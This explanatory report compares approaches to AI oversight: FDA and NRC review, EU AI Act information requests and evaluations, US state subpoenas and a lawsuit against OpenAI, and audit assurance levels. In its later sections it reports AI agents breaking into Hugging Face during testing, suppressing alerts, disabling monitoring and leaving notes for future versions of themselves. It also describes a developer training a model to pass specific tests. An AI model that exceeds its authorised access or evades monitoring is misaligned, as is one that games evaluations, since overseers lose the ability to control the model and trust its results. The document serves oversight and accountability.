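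One exchange between Oklo and NRC staff resembles the problem with M. To fill a gap in its accident method, Oklo proposed requiring users of the method to have an NRC-approved quality assurance programme. The staff replied that such a programme did not by itself give users enough detail to apply the method. An AI developer makes the same mistake when it answers a question about test results by describing its safety team.

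The NRC denied the application under section 2.108 of its regulations, which lets the agency deny an application if the applicant fails to respond to a request for information within 30 days or another period the agency sets. Oklo had responded several times, but the NRC still denied its application for "failure to supply information", so in practice it treated responses without substance as a failure to respond.

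The denial was "without prejudice", meaning Oklo could apply again. The NRC made no finding about whether the reactor was safe, and Oklo could demand a hearing within 30 days of the official notice. World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* reports the company's reply that its application was the first the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant, so there were "many new things for all to learn from". Oklo said it would supply more information and keep working with the regulator. It later redesigned Aurora as a much larger reactor and began to prepare a new application. In July 2025 it announced that the NRC had completed a readiness assessment of the first part, checking it for gaps before Oklo formally applies.

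### How the FDA screens medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks whether a submission is complete before it judges quality. Many medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Under the FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022), a reviewer has 15 calendar days to go through a checklist. If an item is missing and the maker has not explained why, the reviewer will generally refuse the submission and return the checklist with the gaps marked. If the maker does not fill the gaps within 180 days, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn. If the FDA misses the 15-day deadline, the submission moves on to full review.

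At this stage the reviewer should not refuse a submission for weak evidence. If a similar checklist required M's developer to report the result of its misuse test, "6 in 10,000" would pass even if the team had misjudged four of the answers. The reviewer could catch that error only in the full review.

What a checklist covers matters a great deal. The FDA's checklists from the 1990s dealt largely with administrative matters, so the agency accepted many inadequate submissions and its staff spent their time writing long letters asking for what was missing. The current checklists also cover the technical content reviewers need, such as a description of the device's materials and design.

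Since October 2023, most makers have had to use an electronic template called eSTAR. The FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* explains that a properly prepared template should already be complete, so the agency runs a technical screening instead of the checklist review. The agency checks that the maker's answers accurately describe the device and that the maker has included at least one attachment for each relevant request, according to FDA Law Blog's *Electronic Submission Template for Medical Device 510(k) Submissions*. An incomplete template again puts the submission on hold for up to 180 days.

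During the full review, the FDA can formally request additional information, which puts the review on hold. The maker has 180 days to address every deficiency, with no extensions. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time on hold.

#### What the FDA asks about AI

For devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, the most detailed advice is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It recommends that a maker provide, among other things:

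- the version of the model it tested, any differences from the version it will release, and how they might affect safety and effectiveness;
- the controls that kept the test data away from the people developing the model;
- the criteria for success, fixed before the test;
- an explanation of any changes to the test plan during the study, and which of them were major or minor;
- results for subgroups of patients, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group;
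- where clinicians' judgements serve as the correct answers, how many clinicians took part, their qualifications and how much they disagreed.

The FDA wants the version history to tell whether the maker "adjusted opportunistically in light of the test data". A model tuned until it passes one particular test may do worse on new patients. M's developer could likewise train it to refuse the 10,000 test requests without making it refuse others.

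The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency has completed a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on changes that a maker plans in advance.

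Generative AI is harder to document on a form because users can ask it almost anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to the law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency acknowledged that exhaustive testing of such devices may not be practical. It is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and its maker would then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not commit the agency to anything.

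### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act similarly requires some high-risk systems to pass review by notified bodies, which are private organisations licensed to certify products. Annex VII governs their work.

A notified body first examines the developer's technical documentation. It gets full access to the developer's training and testing data where its task requires it. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself. If other reasonable means fail to settle the matter, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its parameters.

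If the system does not meet the Act's requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. The developer can appeal a refusal. It must also declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot quietly apply to several at once.

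Few developers will go through this procedure. It is required mainly for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose developers have not fully applied official technical standards. The developer of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. For AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, the body that certifies the product also gets most of these powers over the AI. None of this applies until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. A general-purpose model such as M does not need a certificate.

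### Releasing a frontier model without approval

Neither EU law nor US federal or state law requires a regulator to approve the release of a frontier model as such. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice sends the AI Office a model report before release but does not have to wait for a reply. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish documents, but no official has to approve them first. New York's original RAISE Act came closer to requiring approval. It banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it left that judgement to the developer, and the 2026 amendment removed the ban.

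China is the main exception. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch. This process resembles a licence in form, but less so in the risks it covers, because the review concentrates on prohibited content.

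A vague answer does not stop a developer that needs no prior approval to sell its model. Oklo could not build while its answers were inadequate, so much of the harm from delay fell on it. M's developer could keep selling M while the AI Office wrote letters. The government also has to prove more. To win a penalty under SB 53, California's Attorney General has to show that the developer broke the law, whereas the NRC only had to show that it lacked the information to continue its review.

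If a developer's answers to its formal requests are insufficient, the European Commission can still evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request faces the same maximum fine as one that gives the Commission a misleading reply. An inadequate answer can therefore lead to a model's removal from the EU market, but only after release and several further steps.

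The state laws make it easier to punish a missing document than a poor one. A large developer that publishes no transparency report has clearly violated SB 53. If it publishes a report that contains only "we test our models rigorously before release", the Attorney General would have to argue that this falls short of the summary the Act requires.

### Rewriting a vague statement

The statement "we test our models rigorously before release" is too vague for a reviewer to accept or reject, because it could be shown false only if the company ran no tests. The table breaks the statement into fields, with invented answers for M. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

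| Field | Answer a reviewer could check | Answer to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint 7 of M, with filter version 4 | "Our latest model" |
| Date | 9 to 13 March 2026; release on 11 May | "Before release" |
| Test | 10,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, one answer each | "A wide range of challenging prompts" |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, set on 2 March | "An acceptable level" |
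| Result | M complied with 6 of 10,000 | "Passed" |
| Exceptions | 40 requests timed out and the team ran them again; English only | Blank |
| Responsible person | Names of the engineer who ran the test and the manager who approved it | "The safety team" |
| Location of the log | Folder M-2026-03 on the evaluation server, kept until May 2036 | "Available internally" |

The developer could then replace its sentence with this one:

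> Between 9 and 13 March 2026, we sent 10,000 English-language requests for help with cyberattacks to checkpoint 7 of M, running with filter version 4. It complied with 6 of them. The limit we had set on 2 March was fewer than 1 in 1,000.

The word "rigorously" has gone. A reader can judge from the details how rigorous the test was.

A clerk with no training in AI could do the first check. The clerk would return a submission that left "exceptions" blank but accept one that had "none" written there, because writing "none" commits a named person to a statement that could be checked against the log.

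An engineer would do the second check and might still find the answers inadequate. She could ask whether users in May got filter version 4 or a later one. She could also object that the test was too small. If the 10,000 requests were a random sample of the relevant kind, 6 cases of compliance would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 1.3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and the upper end is over the limit. If M had complied with 60 of 100,000 requests, the range would be about 0.5 to 0.8 in 1,000, all below the limit.

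Her written questions need to be as precise as the answers she wants. If she writes "Please provide more information about your testing", the developer can reply with another general paragraph about its rigour. "List every change to the filters between 13 March and 11 May, and give the test result for the version you released" is much harder to answer vaguely, and if the developer leaves out the result, she can point to the part of the question it did not answer.

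### Form-filling and delay

Critics of checklists argue that companies learn to fill in the boxes without improving the product, while the regulator loses time on paperwork. Brundage and colleagues, who favour strict audits of AI developers, also warn that such audits could become a "checkbox exercise". The FDA's older checklists support the first complaint, since submissions could pass them and still lack what reviewers needed.

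Device makers generally supported the FDA's draft refuse-to-accept policy but found some of the criteria too subjective, according to The Gray Sheet's *Industry Says FDA's "Refuse To Accept" 510(k) Guidance Is Too Subjective*. Citeline's *More Leeway For Reviewers In Updated 510(k) 'Refuse-To-Accept' Policy* reported that the FDA later gave reviewers more freedom to decide which items they needed, so that they could resolve gaps without repeatedly stopping the review clock. Such discretion can keep a trivial gap from holding up a good submission, but it makes decisions less consistent and predictable than strict criteria do.

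A checklist should only decide whether a review can begin. M's developer could complete all eight fields and still fail the engineer's check. But the completed fields save the engineer from spending weeks finding out which model the company tested, and they make it easier to prove that an answer was false.

The Oklo case also suggests that leniency at the first check can cause delay. The NRC departed from its usual practice by accepting an application with known gaps. Almost two years later, the full technical review had not begun, though the process had been paused for about half of that time at Oklo's request. An early refusal might have led Oklo to start filling the gaps sooner, although the company's new approach to safety might have taken just as long to explain.

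Unusual products need some flexibility. The FDA lets a maker explain why an item does not apply or why it took a different approach, and judges the explanation in the full review. A frontier developer whose model has no separate filter could likewise explain that under "model version". No EU or US law would delay the release while a reviewer considered the explanation, so the developer would lose no sales.

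## Demanding records during an investigation

A regulator that cannot delay a model's release can still investigate the developer afterwards and demand its records. The European Commission has had binding powers to do so over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. US state attorneys general can do it under older consumer protection laws. Both used these powers in August 2026, a few weeks after agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during a cybersecurity test. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps without a human directing each one.)

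### The European Commission's powers

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first tool of choice. It says the Commission may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not sufficient. The formal powers become more severe from one article of the AI Act to the next.

#### Requests for information (Article 91)

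Under Article 91, the Commission can send a developer a request for information (RFI), a formal demand for documents or answers. It can ask for the technical documentation that the Act requires and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. This additional information could include M's 10,000 answers, if the developer still had them.

The RFI must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains "fully responsible" if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If M's developer had run a second test with a worse result and its law firm left that test out of the reply, the Commission could hold the developer responsible.

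Articles 91 to 93 do not mention questioning employees or searching offices. To find out why M's team counted four answers as refusals, the AI Office would have to ask the company, which could choose who wrote the explanation.

#### The Commission's own evaluation (Article 92)

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's answers are insufficient or, regardless of those answers, to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

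The procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, let it request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. If that logging stayed on, M's developer could read the evaluators' requests and train M to refuse them.

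An engineer with this access could learn how M behaves now by sending it 10,000 new requests and reading every answer. To check the figure from March, she would also need the original answers, or at least the checkpoint and filters from that test.

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access. In May, OpenAI offered it access to the model GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The new powers remove that dependence, but using them takes staff. In the months before the powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

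#### Required measures (Article 93)

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures as severe as recalling the model. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A vague reply to an RFI would therefore not be enough for the Commission to make M's developer add new filters. The AI Office would first have to test M.

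A developer can also offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and then declare that it has no further grounds for action. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks those commitments or if its decision to close the case was based on incomplete or misleading information.

Under the same rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

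#### Fines (Article 101)

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the Act's underlying rules; giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer; ignoring an RFI; or refusing access for an evaluation. A developer therefore risks as large a fine for concealing a breach as for the breach itself.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest miscount could still lead to a fine if the developer should have caught it. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

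The Commission has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. Signatories to the Code of Practice must keep records for ten years, so the records should usually be available for as long as the Commission can impose a fine.

### The first European requests

The Commission's first RFIs went to two groups of companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the first group included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission asked them about three subjects:

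- how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks;
- how independent outsiders evaluate the models;
- how the companies monitor the models once they are on the market.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said that the Commission wanted to know what these companies had in place and how they had used external experts. A policy document is a weaker answer to the second question, because a company that has used external experts can name them and produce their reports.

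The second group was more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission told them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Compliance with these RFIs was simpler to check because a reader can see at once whether a company has supplied a summary, though confirming that the summary is accurate takes more work.

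Published accounts give different dates for the RFIs. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Mondaq dates the first RFIs to Saturday 29 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the Commission's action on LinkedIn that weekend and that the Commission made a statement on 1 September. The RFIs to the larger group had therefore gone out by 26 August, and the later dates probably reflect when the Commission discussed them publicly.

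#### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also reported incidents during tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office had asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. The office was still analysing the companies' answers to the August RFIs.

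Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that AI companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A regulator can't tell from a dozen accurate reports whether there were a dozen incidents or a hundred. To find out, it has to ask for the full list and ask how the company searched for incidents.

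Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that the Commission had opened an investigation into the two companies. Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest it had not yet done so. She said that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission could also open investigations.

The companies may also dispute the Commission's authority over incidents during testing. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers read the Act as covering only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. He said this had happened in the Hugging Face case. The dispute matters for that case because, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*,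 OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved.

### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

On 20 August 2026, Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), his office said it wanted to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Earlier that month, Alabama and other states had written to OpenAI, demanding that it stop the tests that led to the incident until it could show that it could run them safely.

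The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests and gave OpenAI until 14 September to respond. The requests cover:

- **People:** the names of all staff involved in the incident or the testing that led to it, and of everyone who had raised concerns about the safety or security of model testing, with the documents on those concerns.
- **The incident:** all documents about it and the preceding tests, the systems and accounts involved, how OpenAI discovered it, and the losses it caused.
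- **Safety measures:** a detailed description of those in place during the tests, the documents behind that description, and OpenAI's policies for keeping evaluations safe.
- **Models and tests:** material on the unreleased model and on evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks.
- **Other incidents:** any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models, their use of exposed login details, and notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves.

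The two requests on safety measures let the state compare OpenAI's own description of the measures with documents written before the incident. If the description mentions a daily review of alerts and OpenAI cannot produce a review from early July, the state can ask why.

The instructions address common ways a company can avoid producing an awkward document. OpenAI must produce earlier versions of each document as well as the current one. If it no longer has a document, it must describe the contents and explain where the document went. If someone destroyed it, OpenAI must say who, when, how and why. OpenAI must also say if it has nothing that matches a request. The state also asks for each file's creation and last-modified dates, which would help it notice if someone had rewritten a "July policy" in August.

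OpenAI may withhold documents under legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients. For each document it withholds, it must list the date, authors, recipients and subject, and explain its claim of privilege. The subpoena does not name trade secrets or security as grounds for withholding anything.

Finally, someone at OpenAI must swear in an affidavit that the search was complete and that nobody concealed or altered anything. The affidavit is also a written assurance and, like the letter about M, contains the phrase "to the best of my knowledge and belief". But it comes with the documents, and it must name the people who can testify that the response is complete, so the state knows whom to question.

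The subpoena's breadth is also a weakness. It covers "all" documents about the incident and defines "relating to" as relevant in any way. A large company could have a huge number of these, and its lawyers could reasonably object to the burden or spend weeks negotiating the scope. A narrower request, such as "every monitoring alert from the test environment between 1 and 20 July, with the name of the person who reviewed it", would leave less to argue about. But the investigator would have to know that such alerts existed, and early in an investigation she may not.

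### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October. The subpoena contained additional questions about "cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its AI models", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

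On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. In response to the subpoenas, the state says, it had received only:

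- some publicly available information;
- OpenAI's blog posts;
- redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, with general descriptions of selected incidents.

If this account is accurate, the state asked for records and received mostly assurances and summaries. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the cases, an outsider cannot tell how serious they were or what OpenAI counted as losing control. An outsider could answer most of those questions if the list gave each case's date, the model, what the agent did, which systems it reached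 and when a human noticed.

#### The safety statements that California calls misleading

The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. The table lists the main statements, as the state describes them, alongside the state's allegations. The last column lists records that could help a court decide who is right.

| OpenAI's statement, according to the state | The state's allegation | Records that could test it |
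|---|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents were misusing other parties' resources | Monitoring alerts, with the time and the person who reviewed each one |
| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | It continued testing despite evidence that the safeguards were insufficient | Security reviews, and the decisions to proceed after them |
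| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Monitoring logs, and internal messages from those days |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies, and it removes some protections for experiments | The policies, and any approvals of exceptions |

The state's complaint also cites later events, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

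Much of this evidence came from OpenAI, including the count of more than 80 cases and the October report. That makes it hard for the company to deny the events, but the state still has to prove the statements were misleading. If OpenAI discovered the weakness in its monitoring only in October, an earlier claim of robust monitoring could have been wrong but sincere. Dated internal records would show who knew about the problem and when.

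#### The legal claims and OpenAI's reply

The lawsuit brings one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry, and another that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to show that the incident meets SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. It also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments.

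OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. Before the lawsuit, the company had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

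No court has ruled on the allegations. Both sides could be partly right about the records, since a company can publish a detailed report on one incident and still refuse to hand over files on others. The lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain those files, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and decide whether its reasons for withholding them are valid.

### Missing records and justified redactions

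An investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong. Alabama's deadline fell about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and California sued two months after that. The threat of an investigation may make developers more careful, but the documents arrive too late to prevent the incident that prompted the request.

By the time investigators demand records, some may not exist. Alabama can require OpenAI to account for a destroyed document, but it cannot obtain an alert that the monitoring system never raised. A subpoena also could not recover M's answers if the developer had saved only the summary sheet. Investigators therefore depend on standing duties to document and retain test results, and these duties are weak for frontier models in the US states.

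A developer may also have good reasons to black out parts of a document:

- **Legal privilege.** A company needs to be able to ask its lawyers frankly whether it broke the law. In US law, though, the privilege protects the conversation and not the underlying facts. M's test log does not become privileged because someone emails it to a lawyer.
- **Trade secrets.** Details of how a company trains its models could be worth a great deal to competitors. But companies can stretch this claim too far. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency rules by claiming that even a system's basic functions are proprietary.
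- **Security.** The folder on M contains working attack code, and a report on a break-in may describe a weakness that nobody has yet repaired.

The last two are mainly reasons to limit who sees a document, and much weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator who must keep it confidential. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the EU rule, which requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the AI Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, including source code. Margoni and King's *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026) describes the general pattern as sensitive information going to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

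The Commission's July rules also make it harder for a company to mark everything confidential. When the Commission builds a case for a fine, it can require the company to justify confidentiality for each document or part of a document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each piece of information removed. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Even when a confidentiality claim succeeds, the Commission keeps the full document.

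Confidentiality rules work only if the regulator can keep the material safe. Developers submit their documents through EU SEND, which the European Commission says protects their confidentiality and integrity. A model's weights would be a much more valuable target than a report. The Decoder reported that when journalists asked in May 2026 how the Commission would secure access to a frontier model, its spokesperson said only that it would take the necessary precautions. The July rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before it appoints the experts. If the developer lets the experts examine the weights on its own machines, they can run their tests without creating another copy that could be stolen.

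## How an auditor tests a claim against the records

To test the claim properly, an auditor with the folder on M breaks the claim into parts, traces each part to the records, and then looks for records that the developer left out. Checking the arithmetic on the summary sheet would take her a minute, but she would learn very little about whether the claim is true.

### Auditing the claim about M

The claim is that "under its deployed safeguards, model M complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks". The auditor first splits it into parts, any of which could be false while the others are true:

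- The team tested the version of M that users received.
- The filters in the test were the ones the developer deployed.
- The requests were a fair sample of requests for help with cyberattacks.
- The team correctly judged which answers counted as compliance.
- The true rate, allowing for chance, is below 1 in 1,000.

This step can reveal that a claim covers more than was tested. All 10,000 test requests were in English, but the claim covers requests in any language.

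She then traces each part to a source record, preferably one made at the time for a purpose other than convincing an auditor. For the second part, that would be the log of changes to the filters. If the developer replaced filter version 4 with version 5 on 20 April, the March test is only indirect evidence about the safeguards that users encountered in May. Tracing can catch unsupported statements, copying errors and results from the wrong version, but not a bad result that the developer left out, because the auditor starts from what the developer chose to report.

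She looks for omissions by working in the opposite direction, from the raw logs to the report. The evaluation server keeps a list of every test run. Suppose it includes a run on 5 March in which M complied with 14 of 10,000 requests, and the developer never reported it. There may be a good reason, such as a filter that failed to load, but a note written in March would be better evidence of that than one written during the week of the audit. She would also check the 40 requests that timed out, in case M had started to write attack code before the connection dropped. If somebody had deleted the 5 March run from the server, she would need a record kept elsewhere, such as the bill for computing time.

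Next she has to decide how many answers to reread. The team wrongly marked 4 of 9,994 answers as refusals. If she rereads 500 at random, she has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. For a 95% chance, she would have to reread about 5,300. A more efficient method is to read every "refusal" that contains computer code, which might be 200 answers. She should still read some of the others at random, since the team may have made mistakes she didn't think to search for.

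Re-performance means repeating the developer's work to see whether it gives the same result. The auditor can have a second person judge the stored answers without seeing the team's verdicts, which tests the scoring. She can also send the 10,000 requests to checkpoint 7 again, which tests whether the team described its set-up correctly. A model's answers vary from run to run, so 9 cases of compliance instead of 6 would not be surprising, but 40 would mean that something differed between the two tests. Sending new requests of the same kind would help her find out whether the developer had trained M to refuse the specific requests in the test.

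Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down. The auditor should speak to the engineer who ran the test, without his manager present, and ask what the worst result was and whether anyone objected to the release. His answers are still only statements, so if he says that a colleague objected, the auditor should ask for the message in which the colleague did so.

Finally, she writes a conclusion that a reader can't mistake for a broader one:

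> In the test of 9 to 13 March 2026, checkpoint 7 of M with filter version 4 complied with 10 of 10,000 English-language requests, not 6 as the developer reported. This does not support the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. The developer could not show us a test of filter version 5, which it released with M on 11 May. We did not examine requests in other languages.

The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor publishes her finding, but not to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. A new filter would make this finding lapse.

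### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other industries offer two levels of confidence. For *limited assurance*, an auditor mainly asks questions and checks that the figures are plausible. She usually concludes that she found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, she gathers enough evidence to state positively that the claim is right in all important respects. This provides a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

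An auditor who read M's folder, added up the verdicts and interviewed the engineer could honestly give limited assurance on the figure of 6 in 10,000, despite the four misjudged answers. She would probably have caught them in the work needed for reasonable assurance. That work costs more, so the right level of assurance depends partly on how much harm an error could do.

#### The four AI Assurance Levels

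Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and they assume that large investments begin soon in their dates for the two highest levels.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
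| Access | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions; staff in several departments | All models and training data; any process or decision; all relevant staff and safety-related messages | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and physical inspections at short notice |
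| Methods | The auditor's own tests; brief attempts to defeat safeguards; review of documents | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Several independent teams; cryptographic and hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
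| Cannot detect | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
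| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

In their view every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2.

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. This is the first level that would clearly satisfy the rule in Facebook's 2019 order against relying primarily on management's word. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her and that the areas she sampled are typical. If M's developer had hidden the 5 March run on a separate server, she could easily miss it.

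The AAL-3 auditor drops most of those assumptions but still trusts the monitoring equipment. An audit must reach AAL-4 for its conclusion to hold up against a company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, but they say it appears infeasible today.

They also warn that an auditor who correctly assesses what she examined can still misjudge the company. M might be well protected while the same developer runs a more capable model internally with no filters. They therefore want audits to cover whole companies, including their computing hardware and decision-making.

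### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, count METR's review among the first AAL-1 audits.

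According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied:

- the report without redactions, and a draft of the internal review;
- sample data from tests of the models' behaviour;
- internal evidence for an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomy;
- answers to METR's questions, in writing and in calls.

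METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its review depended on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that Anthropic had told METR everything essential to judging the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI had answered a similar checklist for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this increased confidence in the test results.

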